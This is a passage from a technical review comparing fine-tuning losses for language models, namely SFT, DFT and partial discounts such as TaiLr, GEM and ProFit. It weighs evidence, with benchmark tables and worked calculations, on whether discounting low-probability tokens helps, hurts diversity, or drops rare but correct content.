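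The missing term explains why the optimum differs. In *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) weight the cross-entropy term by λ and the spreading term by 1 − λ, and find that the best Q is proportional to P^(λ/(1−λ)). With equal weights, the best Q is P itself. When the cross-entropy term has twice the weight of the spreading term, the best Q is proportional to P², as it is with the discount *p*^0.5. As the weight of the spreading term approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most common continuation, as it does under DFT.

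The reverse-KL reading is a fair guide to the direction of DFT's effect, since outputs narrow and omissions are penalised only lightly. But it misleads in two ways. A sufficiently flexible model would still recover the demonstrators' frequencies under reverse KL, but not under DFT. Reverse KL also strongly corrects a model that confidently writes something no demonstrator would, whereas DFT multiplies the whole correction, including the downward push on the wrong token, by *p*, the probability the model gives the demonstrated token. If the model gives 0.95 to a wrong token and 0.01 to the demonstrated one, the push on the wrong token is −0.0095 under DFT and −0.95 under SFT.

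### Partial discounts

Neither 2023 paper uses the full weight *p*. Zhang and colleagues multiply each token's SFT gradient by η + (1 − η)*p*, where η is between 0 and 1, so even the least likely token keeps a weight of at least η. They warn that a model trained to convergence with η = 0 would produce only its single most likely text, and in their experiments η = 0 led to degenerate writing. They chose η = 0.1 for GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles. By the same calculation as before, this would turn frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02.

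The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on 50,000 texts from each of three collections, then had the models continue held-out passages by sampling from their unaltered distributions. Raters compared continuations from the largest model after MixCE and after ordinary training, making 315 judgements per collection. They preferred MixCE by 135 to 85 on Wikipedia articles and 139 to 79 on web pages. On stories, which vary most, they slightly preferred ordinary training, by 119 to 111. They judged the remaining pairs equal.

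Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew P. They generated artificial word sequences from fixed transition probabilities and measured how closely small models recovered those probabilities. With 1,000 words and probabilities taken from web text, the error was 0.081 for forward KL, 0.330 for reverse KL and 0.075 for a mixture of the two. Reverse KL was much better at avoiding impossible word pairs, but it was so much less accurate elsewhere that its overall error was about four times that of forward KL, even though the two objectives have the same optimum in theory.

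Ji and colleagues call their method TaiLr and use the weight *p* / (γ + (1 − γ)*p*), which equals DFT's weight at γ = 1 and SFT's at γ = 0. They recommend a lower γ when the data is more varied, because a single demonstrated token then represents the whole distribution less well. The best setting was about 0.1 for translating German into English and about 0.00001 for writing stories. Without the floor they put under the weight, γ = 0.1 would turn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.69, 0.29 and 0.02, which reduces the rare continuation sharply and changes the others much less. At γ = 0.00001, a token with a probability of 0.01 keeps 99.9 percent of its SFT weight, so almost all the discounting falls on tokens with a probability close to zero under the model.

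A discount of this kind can even make outputs more varied. Ji and colleagues trained small models on image captions generated by another model. They measured how much each model's sentences overlapped with one another, so a lower score means more variety. The training data scored 30.83, the output of the model trained the ordinary way scored 33.27, and the output of the model trained with TaiLr, which applies the discount, scored 28.91.

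### What happens to diversity in practice

Ordinary SFT also narrows a model's outputs, even though its objective is mode-covering. This happens because matching frequencies requires several demonstrations of the same situation, and a typical fine-tuning set has only one response per prompt. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on small datasets as focusing narrowly on the few responses observed, at the expense of other plausible ones.

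Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trace the loss of variety to two features of the SFT gradient. It lowers the probability of even sensible alternatives, so a demonstration of "I like coffee" also makes "tea" less likely, and it keeps doing so after the demonstrated token is already the most likely one. In its simplest form, their method, GEM, lowers the probability of only the model's most likely token, and stops once that is the demonstrated token. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, GEM beat SFT by 5 points on chat and 8 points on code when the model could make repeated attempts.

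The direction of KL divergence alone doesn't determine whether a method reduces diversity. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that GEM corresponds to minimising reverse KL with an added reward for entropy, yet it increases diversity. GEM also doesn't discount unlikely tokens. If the model strongly favours another token, GEM pushes up the demonstrated one about as strongly as SFT does. It preserves diversity by not pushing up demonstrated tokens that are already more likely than the alternatives, whereas DFT keeps pushing their probabilities towards 1.

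*InfoSFT* repeats the original mathematics training and gives the most direct comparison of SFT and DFT. During training, the DFT model's predictive entropy falls towards zero, so its answers become nearly deterministic, while the SFT model's entropy stays high. The paper also reports pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct. In the table, "single answer" means that the model always takes its most likely token, which removes sampling noise.

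| Model and test | Single answer: SFT / DFT | Pass@8: before / SFT / DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 61.6 / 59.2 | 77.5 / 81.1 / 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | 31.3 / 30.1 | 63.4 / 54.4 / 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 53.4 / 65.4 | 82.9 / 84.4 / 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 39.9 / 34.1 | 68.0 / 62.1 / 58.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 24.0 / 15.5 | 20.5 / 57.4 / 29.6 |
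| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | 8.4 / 6.0 | 6.8 / 31.7 / 15.2 |

SFT scores higher in five of the six comparisons in each column, though the paper's text describes SFT's lead as general. The single-answer scores support the earlier suspicion that much of DFT's advantage comes from making sampling less noisy, but they do not prove it. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained the same Llama model with the loss −*p* and got 25.29 on MATH500, well above the 15.5 here, so the training or test set-up must also differ.

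For the Qwen models, DFT and SFT differ by a few points either way in pass@8, the chance of finding a correct answer in eight attempts. On AMC, both methods leave these models with a lower pass@8 than before training, so SFT loses rare correct answers as well. For Llama, DFT's pass@8 is about half of SFT's. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, DFT scores slightly higher than SFT on a single answer (41.8 against 40.9) but much lower on pass@8 (54.4 against 66.3).

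These experiments measure how varied a model's answers are. None of them tracks a known minority of demonstrations through training to see whether the model drops it, so the evidence that DFT drops rare demonstrations in particular is mathematical.

### One good answer or many

Narrowing a model's range of answers does little harm when a task has one good answer, but can do great harm when it has thousands. Ji and colleagues tested both kinds of task, and included a version of GOLD that uses the weight *p*. In translation, GOLD scored 34.68 for overlap with a reference translation, slightly better than the 34.27 from ordinary training. In story-writing, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 84.28 percent with ordinary training to 46.98 percent with GOLD, and the rate of repetition nearly tripled. TaiLr, with its discount tuned to each task, beat both methods in translation and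 story-writing.

The case for mode-seeking is that people judge a model by what it writes. Zhang and colleagues observe that human raters would still give high marks to a model that always produces the same few excellent texts. Someone who wants a correct proof seldom needs a second one. If the continuation with frequency 0.1 is a mistake, a model that matches the demonstrators will repeat it in a tenth of the cases where the same choice comes up.

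But a developer can often get the same benefit without changing the loss. In the example, an SFT model that always takes its most likely token also gives the most common continuation every time. Zhang and colleagues found that a milder method, excluding only the least likely tokens during generation, worked for GPT-2. With plain sampling, their largest model scored 0.75 for resemblance to human-written Wikipedia text after ordinary training and 0.95 after MixCE. When they excluded the least likely tokens, and tuned how many to exclude, the scores were 0.96 and 0.97. A developer can undo narrowing done during generation by changing a setting, but it is much harder to recover a continuation that training has driven to a probability near zero.

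Frequency is also a poor test of quality. A rare demonstration may come from the one person who knew the answer, yet DFT's optimum gives it no more probability than a typing error. Developers who plan to use RL after fine-tuning have another reason to keep rare demonstrations. RL improves a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question, which doesn't work if the answers are all the same.

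## What are the low-probability tokens in real demonstrations?

The case for discounting unlikely tokens depends on what those tokens are in real demonstrations. Researchers have variously described them as punctuation, rare names, replaceable wording and key steps in a calculation. They disagree partly because they used different data and chose the tokens in different ways.

### What researchers saw when they looked

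In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the training tokens before and after fine-tuning. SFT raised probabilities generally, and most of all for the tokens that started lowest. DFT left more tokens with very high probabilities and more with very low ones. The very low group was mostly common words and punctuation, including "the", "let" and the comma. Wu and colleagues suggest that models may not need to fit grammatical words as confidently as words that carry meaning.

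This is weak evidence that unlikely tokens are unimportant. The paper gives no counts, and "the" and the comma are so common that they would appear in almost any group of English tokens. The list also describes the data after DFT had lowered some probabilities, so these may not be the tokens that were unlikely before DFT. In a maths solution, "let" often has more than a grammatical role. For example, "let x be the number of apples" chooses a variable and begins an approach.

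Diao and colleagues sorted tokens by entropy and probability and drew a word cloud for each group. The high-entropy tokens included reasoning connectors, general nouns and abstract verbs such as "vary" and "depends". The tokens with low entropy and low probability (for example, "Jayden" and "modpacks", which are bundles of game modifications) included specific entities, rare technical terms and noise. A word cloud omits the context of each word, so readers can't tell whether "Jayden" was a mistake or an arbitrary name. Wrong final answers are unlikely to explain the low-probability tokens in the maths data, because Diao and colleagues kept only solutions with verified answers.

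Yu and colleagues give quite different examples of tokens that contradict a confident model. They used Qwen3-8B to score solutions from Minerva Math, a set of quantitative problems, and compared each token's rank among the model's candidates with the rank expected from the model's uncertainty. Tokens that ranked much lower than expected included a fraction command, an opening brace and the result "0". Yu and colleagues consider these critical to the calculation, although the brace and the fraction command could also reflect notational habit. Replaceable words such as "them" and "all" ranked about where expected. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each kind is.

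### Is it mostly replaceable wording?

*ProFit* makes the most systematic case that unlikely tokens are incidental choices of wording. Its researchers collected several reference answers to the same question and had Google's Gemini-3-Pro label tokens as "core" if they were essential to the reasoning, or "trivial" if they were interchangeable choices of style. They then measured the tokens' probabilities under Qwen3-4B-Base. Core tokens clustered at high probabilities, while trivial tokens were much more spread out and made up most of the low-probability tokens. A test of whether the two groups had the same distribution gave a p-value of one in a million.

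That test shows that the groups differ, but not what share of the unlikely tokens are trivial. Suppose a set has 400 core tokens and 100 trivial ones, and 5 percent of the core tokens and 15 percent of the trivial ones are unlikely. A trivial token is then three times as likely as a core token to be in the unlikely group, but that group still has 20 core tokens and 15 trivial ones. The two labels also don't separate errors from correct tokens. In the kiln response, "exhaust" and the mistaken "180" both determine whether the answer is right, so a judge might well call both core.

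The ProFit method ignores every token whose current probability is at or below a fixed threshold and trains normally on the rest. The researchers fine-tuned five models on 2,000 highly rated demonstrations from a general instruction dataset. The scores are averages over five tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | ProFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
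| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 14.67 | 28.51 | 30.20 | 31.49 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.92 | 41.39 | 50.30 | 52.33 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 53.08 | 51.20 | 56.38 | 58.72 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.07 | 28.03 | 27.10 | 28.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.07 | 26.70 | 22.38 | 27.04 |

ProFit has the best average for every model, but its lead over SFT is only about half a point or less on OLMo and Llama. Its largest lead, 10.94 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, comes mainly from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where SFT reduced the model's score from 82.50 to 55.43 and ProFit raised it to 87.55. Dropping unlikely tokens clearly prevented some damage. But learning unfamiliar phrasing, errors or unfamiliar content could all have caused that damage, so we can't tell from this result what the tokens were.

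Another experiment in the paper tests the wording explanation more directly. If fitting the accidental phrasing of one reference answer hurts SFT, training on three different answers to each question should help. This brought marginal gains on some reasoning tests, but the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 34.1 to 33.5. *ProFit* attributes the poor result to conflicts between the answers, which make training unstable. That may be right, but the experiment still doesn't support the wording explanation.

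According to *ProFit*, the assumption that unlikely tokens are inessential holds mainly for reasoning and mathematics, while in creative writing such tokens may add stylistic variety. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell slightly as the threshold rose, which the paper attributes to rarely mentioned entities falling below it.

### Judging a token by its influence on training

*Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) selects tokens by their estimated influence on training. It starts with 50,000 demonstrations, chosen using quality ratings from language models, and splits them into five parts. The researchers fine-tune the base model on every token in the first part to produce a reference model. One version of the method keeps this model fixed, and another updates it as cleaning proceeds.

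Rho-1, an earlier method used as a baseline, subtracts the reference model's loss on each token from the base model's loss and keeps the tokens with the largest differences. A large difference means that training on other demonstrations made the token easier to predict, so it probably belongs to a pattern those demonstrations share.

However, Rho-1 favors tokens that follow a pattern in other demonstrations, whether or not they are correct. Suppose "Sorry", "exhaust" and "180" in the kiln response all start with a surprisal of 3.9. After training on other demonstrations, which include refusals but nothing about this kiln, the surprisal of "Sorry" might fall to 1.5 while the other two stay at 3.9. Rho-1 would keep the refusal but drop both the correct fault code and the wrong waiting time, because a fact that appears only once looks much like a mistake by this measure.

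*Token Cleaning* keeps 60 percent of tokens by default. The researchers choose this proportion in advance, so the other 40 percent is not an estimate of how much of the data is wrong. *ssToken* (2025), a later selection method, credits Rho-1 with showing that even carefully curated datasets contain "token-level noise and uninformative content". Noise and uninformative content are very different, since a token that the model already predicts perfectly is uninformative but neither wrong nor unlikely.

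### How many demonstrations contain errors?

Human checks usually assess whole responses, and the results vary widely between datasets. *Self-Instruct* (Wang et al., 2022) used GPT-3 to generate about 52,000 instructions with example responses. When 200 of these instructions were checked by a human, only 58 percent of the responses were correct and acceptable. GSM8K's training problems, in contrast, come with human-written solutions, and *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) estimates that fewer than 2 percent of the dataset's problems contain serious errors.

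Neither figure is a rate per token. If 42 percent of responses are faulty and each faulty response has two wrong tokens out of 100, only 0.84 percent of all tokens are wrong, but if the faulty responses answer the wrong question, nearly half the tokens may be worthless. Automatic checkers usually compare only the final answer, so a solution can pass with a mistake in the middle.

### Adding errors on purpose

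Yu and colleagues took 1,000 demonstrations from NuminaMath-CoT and inserted an irrelevant sentence into the middle of 100 of the solutions, so they knew exactly where the noise was. For example, they added a remark about aerobic exercise to a solution about logarithms. They then ranked every response token by surprisal and examined the least likely tenth.

The least likely tenth of tokens contained 39.65 percent of the inserted tokens, about four times the share expected by chance. But inserted tokens were only about 0.8 percent of the data, based on the reported figures, so they made up just 3.25 percent of that tenth, and the rest came from the original solutions. About 60 percent of the inserted tokens fell outside that tenth, probably because an irrelevant sentence becomes predictable once its first few words are in the context.

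Averaging surprisal over longer stretches gave a much clearer signal. Yu and colleagues averaged it over each inserted sentence and over stretches of matching length in the clean solutions. Of the 100 stretches with the highest average, 77 were insertions. A developer would find this harder in practice, because the test relied on knowing where each inserted sentence began and ended. Averaging would also do little to catch a wrong digit, which may be a single unlikely token in an otherwise ordinary line.

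The experiment ranked tokens without training a model on the corrupted solutions, so it doesn't show whether discounting would have helped. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) tested this for image classifiers in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. They replaced a known share of the labels with wrong ones and trained with the loss (1 − *p*^q)/q, from the same family that Li, Qiu and colleagues later applied to language models. With q = 0.7, a partial discount, the classifiers were more accurate than with the ordinary loss. The full discount, which has the same gradient as DFT, often did worse than the ordinary loss because it also gave little weight to difficult images with correct labels.

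Image classification also gives a reason to expect unlikely labels to be wrong. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise wrong labels. A high loss partway through training is therefore a useful warning that a label may be wrong.

This finding carries over only partly to a pretrained language model. An image classifier that starts from random parameters has learned only from its training dataset, so a high loss means that an example fits poorly with the others. A language model's probabilities at the start of fine-tuning come from earlier training on other text, so a correct fact missing from that text has a high loss from the first step, just as an error does. New facts may also appear only once in the demonstrations, with no similar examples to make them easier to learn.

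Errors can also be easy to learn, for example when a model writes the demonstrations and repeats the same mistake. If the model being trained shares that tendency, it may assign the wrong token a high probability from the start, and discounting low-probability tokens will then barely reduce that token's weight.

### How the answer depends on the dataset

Bayes' rule shows how the rates combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of the tokens in a dataset are errors, 5 percent are new content and 93 percent are neither. Suppose also that the model gives a probability below 0.01 to 80 percent of the errors, 40 percent of the new content and 1 percent of everything else. The shares of all tokens that fall below the line are then:

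errors: 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.0160

new content: 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0200

neither: 0.93 × 0.01 = 0.0093

Dividing each share by the total, 0.0453, gives 35 percent errors, 44 percent new content and 21 percent neither. Errors are twice as likely as new content to fall below the threshold, but new content outnumbers them there because it is two and a half times as common in the data.

Changing only the make-up of the dataset completely changes the result. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the chances of falling below the line stay at 80, 40 and 1 percent.

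| Dataset | All tokens: errors / new content / neither | Tokens below 0.01: errors / new content / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed demonstrations, as above | 2 / 5 / 93 | 35 / 44 / 21 |
| Carefully checked solutions to familiar problems | 0.2 / 0.5 / 99.3 | 12 / 15 / 73 |
| Unchecked answers from a weak model | 10 / 2 / 88 | 83 / 8 / 9 |
| Accurate manual for a new product | 1 / 15 / 84 | 10 / 79 / 11 |

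In the checked solutions, most unlikely tokens are ordinary wording and formatting, much as *ProFit* describes. Discounting the tokens below the line would mainly remove errors from the weak model's answers, but from the manual it would mainly remove what the developer wants to teach. At these rates, errors outnumber new content below the line whenever errors are more than half as common as new content in the whole dataset.

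In the mixed dataset, dropping every token below the probability cutoff removes 1.25 tokens of new content for each error. If the other dropped tokens don't matter, this helps only when learning an error does more than 1.25 times as much harm as learning a token of new content does good.

The chances of a token falling below 0.01 also vary, and 80 percent may be too high for errors. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, only about 40 percent of the inserted tokens were among the least likely tenth of tokens. That is a looser cutoff than 0.01, which only 4.5 percent of tokens in the mixed dataset fall below. If 40 percent of the errors in the mixed dataset fell below 0.01, the tokens below that cutoff would be 21 percent errors, 54 percent new content and 25 percent neither.

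Yu and colleagues set their method's starting weights according to where they expect most of the useful knowledge to lie. For mathematics, they expect it to be in tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, so they start with DFT's weight, *p*. For general tasks, they expect it to be in low-probability tokens, so they start with SFT's equal weights.

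## When does discounting help, and when does it hurt?

If the right weights depend on the dataset, developers need a way to tell in advance which kind of dataset they have. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest checking how well the base model already predicts the demonstrations. They recommend discounting unlikely tokens when the base model predicts the demonstrations well, and using the ordinary SFT loss when it predicts them badly.

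### A family of losses

Li and colleagues compare losses from the family (1 − *p*^a)/a, which runs from SFT at *a* = 0 to DFT's equivalent, the "plain *p*" loss, at *a* = 1. For any loss *f*(*p*), the chain rule gives a push on the demonstrated token's logit of −f′(*p*) · *p*(1 − *p*). In this family f′(*p*) = −*p*^(a−1), so

push = *p*^a (1 − *p*)

The push is largest at *p* = a/(a + 1), so raising *a* moves the emphasis towards tokens the model already finds likely.

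| *a* | Push at *p* = 0.01 | Push at *p* = 0.5 | Push at *p* = 0.9 | Push is largest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | *p* near 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.35 | 0.095 | *p* = 0.33 |
| 1 (plain *p*) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 | *p* = 0.5 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.0005 | 0.035 | *p* = 0.91 |

A model's "prior" is what it learned to predict in earlier training. Li and colleagues call a loss prior-leaning if most of its gradient weight falls on medium- or high-probability tokens, and prior-averse if most falls on low-probability tokens. They set no fixed boundary between low and medium. By their definition, SFT is prior-averse and plain *p* is prior-leaning. Focal loss is more prior-averse than SFT. With γ = 2, its push is 1.10 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.003 at *p* = 0.9, compared with 0.90 and 0.10 for SFT.

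These terms describe the shape of a loss, but the gradient in a real training run also depends on how many tokens have each probability. If every token in a dataset starts at a probability of 0.01, plain *p* gives them all the same weight, so its update initially differs from SFT's only in overall size.

### Mathematics, medicine and puzzles

Li and colleagues arrange tasks along a "model-capability continuum" according to how well earlier training has prepared the model for them. Their main measure is the mean token probability, which is the average *p* over all the demonstrated tokens, computed before fine-tuning. They also consider what the pretraining text contained. For example, about 25 percent of Llama 3's pretraining tokens were related to mathematics.

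The three tasks differed in mean token probability. It was 0.76 to 0.81 for worked mathematics solutions, depending on the model, and 0.50 to 0.59 for medical reasoning. The third task used program-generated "figfont" puzzles, in which the model must read text drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Their mean token probability was 0.01 for three models and 0.07 for the fourth.

They trained each model for one pass through about 67,000 mathematics solutions, 23,000 medical examples or 40,000 puzzles. Wang and colleagues later repeated all three comparisons. The mathematics scores below are averages of five tests, the medical scores are averages of ten, and the puzzle scores are the percentage of puzzles answered exactly.

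| Task and model | Before training | Li and colleagues: SFT / plain *p* | Wang and colleagues: SFT / plain *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 / 10.56 | 6.49 / 10.03 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 / 19.11 | 10.80 / 18.30 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 / 32.75 | 16.80 / 32.14 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 / 36.51 | 23.46 / 35.84 |
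| Medicine, Llama-3.2-3B | 19.72 | 40.08 / 37.83 | 41.03 / 38.32 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.75 | 50.49 / 49.40 | 50.21 / 49.77 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.18 | 36.36 / 37.07 | 35.98 / 36.38 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.60 | 35.08 / 35.38 | 34.70 / 34.03 |
| Puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 1.34 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.20 / 0 | 0.78 / 0 |

(The medical averages are recalculated from the ten individual scores. Those printed in *Beyond Log Likelihood* are one to four points lower, but the gaps between the losses are similar.)

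On mathematics, plain *p* clearly performs better in both sets of runs. SFT that leaves out tokens with probability below 0.2 does about as well on all four models. On medicine, the two losses are close on average, but results on individual tests vary a lot. After training with plain *p*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 42.31 on the medical part of GPQA in one set of runs and 26.92 in the other.

Training with plain *p* made the models worse at the puzzles. On a looser measure of similarity to the right answer, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 44.92 before training to 10.15, while SFT raised it to 82.48. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to plain *p* reinforcing wrong tokens to which the model gives high probability. But the loss only raises the probability of demonstrated tokens, so a better explanation may be that it pulls the model towards the most common answer. A model that cannot yet interpret the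 drawings can raise its average *p* by producing the same few common tokens every time.

The evidence that SFT succeeds on the puzzles is much weaker than the evidence that plain *p* fails. With SFT, Wang and colleagues got 0.78 percent from the model that had scored 35.20. Plain *p* again had the lowest similarity score on all four models. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning, Diao and colleagues' method of discounting confident conflicts, reached 47.66 percent on Qwen2.5-7B but zero on the other three. Such swings suggest that a model either learns to read the drawings during a run or doesn't, so a single run is weak evidence of the size of the gap between SFT and plain *p*.

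The three tasks differ in decoding method as well as in the model's preparation. Li and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1.0 in mathematics, but always took the most likely token in medicine and the puzzles. As in DFT's original tests, sampling may have widened plain *p*'s lead in mathematics, the only subject where it won.

### Other tasks and larger models

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in code and in languages with little training text. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 75,000 programming examples raised its average on four tests from 63.6 to 74.7 with SFT and to 77.8 with plain *p*. The language experiments used 95,000 examples in Marathi, Telugu, Nepali, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 7.1 to 16.1 with SFT and to 11.5 with plain *p*, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 7.7 to 16.2 with SFT and to 13.3 with plain *p*. SFT scored higher in all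 seven languages with both models. This is better evidence for the weak end than the puzzle results, because the models improved with both losses and the result didn't depend on one lucky run.

However, Li and colleagues classed the languages as a weak area because the models scored badly on them before training. By that standard, mathematics would be even weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 0.91 percent, but they classed it as strong because the model's mean token probability on it is high. A developer who used test scores to choose a loss would therefore sometimes choose differently from one who used token probabilities.

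They also varied model size while keeping the task the same. On mathematics, plain *p*'s lead grew steadily from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 32-billion one. On general instructions, they trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 140,000 examples and had an automatic judge compare the responses. After a correction for length, the judge preferred the plain-*p* model in 41.0 percent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6 percent at 7 billion and 57.5 percent at 14 billion.

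The paper presents the instruction experiment as one where only the model's size changes, but its appendix lists a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest model, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the middle one and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. The shift towards plain *p* as the models grew may therefore partly reflect the fifty-fold drop in learning rate.

### Which tokens do the damage?

To find out which tokens hold SFT back in mathematics, Li and colleagues ranked the training tokens by their probability under Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before fine-tuning. They then trained the model either only on tokens above a chosen percentile or only on tokens below a chosen percentile. They did this with SFT, plain *p* and the loss log(1 − *p*), whose push equals *p* and is therefore strongest on the most likely tokens.

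Training on only the unlikely tokens gave poor results with all three losses. The least likely 10 percent of tokens accounted for most of the harm from using SFT on all tokens. Training on only the most likely 10 percent, with any of the three losses, beat ordinary SFT on all tokens.

The last result is odd if fine-tuning is supposed to teach mathematics. Over 80 percent of the tokens in this dataset start with a probability above 0.55, so the top tenth must be tokens the model predicts almost perfectly, which contain hardly anything new. Their gradients are tiny, but AdamW compensates, so the model still changes. It probably gains greater confidence in solutions it could already produce, or a more consistent answer format. The experiment thus shows that unlikely tokens interfere with bringing out an existing skill, but not that they are wrong or that a model with something to learn could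 do without them.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that mathematics fine-tuning mainly brings out existing skill. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on solutions to 444 problems, all of which it had already answered correctly at least seven times out of eight. The model improved about as much as it did when trained on 3,000 randomly chosen problems. They also trained four models only on solutions with wrong final answers, and these models reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of models trained on correct solutions. Most of the wrong solutions contained small errors in particular steps of otherwise sensible reasoning, so the result doesn't extend to incoherent solutions.

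In some models, plain *p* seems to depend especially on existing skill. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised the average mathematics score from 19.1 to 44.1, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts went from 62.8 to 62.5 percent. SFT reached a similar average, 42.8, and raised that share to 69.6 percent. The gap in favour of SFT was similar on Qwen2.5-7B, while the two losses were within about a point of each other on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *PriFT* (2026) reports a practical consequence for later training. DFT produced a better model than SFT, but reinforcement learning then improved the DFT model less than the SFT model, especially when the test allowed 16 attempts.

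### What does the theorem explain?

Li and colleagues also prove that plain *p* improves a strong model faster than SFT does, and that SFT improves a weak model faster. They measure improvement by how fast the probability of sampling the correct token rises at the first instant of training.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- A weak model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.
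- For a strong model, the probabilities of the correct token and the demonstrated token add up to at least 0.55 in at least 70 percent of cases. The sum counts the token twice if they are the same.
- The strong model still has room to improve in a sufficient share of cases.
- Each position has exactly one correct token, and training can move every logit independently.
- In the strong case, the demonstrations contain enough wrong tokens.

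The last condition matters most, as a small calculation shows. Let *q* be the model's probability for the correct token, *p* its probability for the demonstrated token, and S the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. The initial rate of improvement is

*w* · *q* · (1 − 2*q* + S) if the demonstrated token is correct

*w* · *q* · (S − *q* − *p*) if it is wrong

where *w* is 1 for SFT and *p* for plain *p*. The first expression is always positive for an imperfect model, and since *p* is below 1, SFT always learns faster from a correct token. Plain *p* can only come out ahead by losing less when the demonstrated token is wrong.

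Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and two others 0.1 each, so S is 0.66. A correct demonstration improves the model at a rate of 0.048 under SFT and 0.038 under plain *p*. A demonstration of a wrong token harms it at a rate of 0.192 under SFT and 0.019 under plain *p*. Plain *p* therefore does better than SFT if more than about 5 percent of the demonstrated tokens are wrong. With cleaner data, SFT improves even this strong model faster. The theorem thus supports discounting when a model is strong and its demonstrations are noisy, which is a narrower claim than the continuum's.

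At the weak end, the result comes entirely from the size of the update. When every token has the same probability, the two losses push the logits in exactly the same direction, but plain *p* pushes less. A higher learning rate would remove this initial difference, and AdamW would remove most of it automatically. Real weak models do not give every token the same probability, so something else must explain why they do poorly with plain *p*. Part of the reason is probably that a few tokens become likely early in training and then account for most of the gradient, while the rest receive little. In the puzzle experiment, plain *p* ended with a lower mean token probability on the training data than SFT, even though that is the quantity plain *p* maximises.

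An experiment in the paper's appendix confirms how much noise matters. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, which already answered 82 percent of the science questions in OpenBookQA correctly. With the original labels, SFT reached 95.0 percent and plain *p* reached 93.4. After they replaced some labels with wrong ones, SFT fell to 27.0 and plain *p* to 91.6. They describe the added noise as small but don't give the amount, which makes SFT's collapse hard to interpret. They also call the clean version "model-weak" and the noisy version "model-strong", but both use the same model and questions, so the terms here describe data quality rather than model capability.

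### One average for a whole dataset

A developer can't tell from a dataset's mean token probability whether to discount its unlikely tokens. Suppose 90 percent of tokens have a probability of 0.88 and the other 10 percent have a probability of 0.08. The mean is 0.80, the same as for the mathematics solutions. The unlikely 10 percent could be awkward wording, which the developer can safely discount, or the fault codes of a new kiln, which the developer wants the model to learn.

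Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of reasoning and general instruction data. Compared with SFT, plain *p* raised the mathematics average from 9.73 to 13.09 but lowered the general-task average from 34.79 to 33.37. The overall average rose by about a point, which hides the loss on general tasks.

Token probability is also an imperfect measure of a model's knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can mislead when a model is poorly calibrated or produces false statements with high confidence. A model can also fail to solve a problem even though it predicts most of the solution's text well, because solutions repeat the question and use standard phrasing. Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics results are consistent with this, although part of its low starting score may come from the format of its answers.

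### Long solutions reverse the result in mathematics

The most serious challenge to the continuum comes from mathematics itself. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained four models on short, medium and long solutions, averaging 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The short solutions came from NuminaMath-CoT, the dataset used for most of the earlier mathematics results. Qwen3-4B wrote the medium and long ones, using its "thinking" mode only for the long ones. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

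| Model | Short: SFT / plain *p* | Medium: SFT / plain *p* | Long: SFT / plain *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
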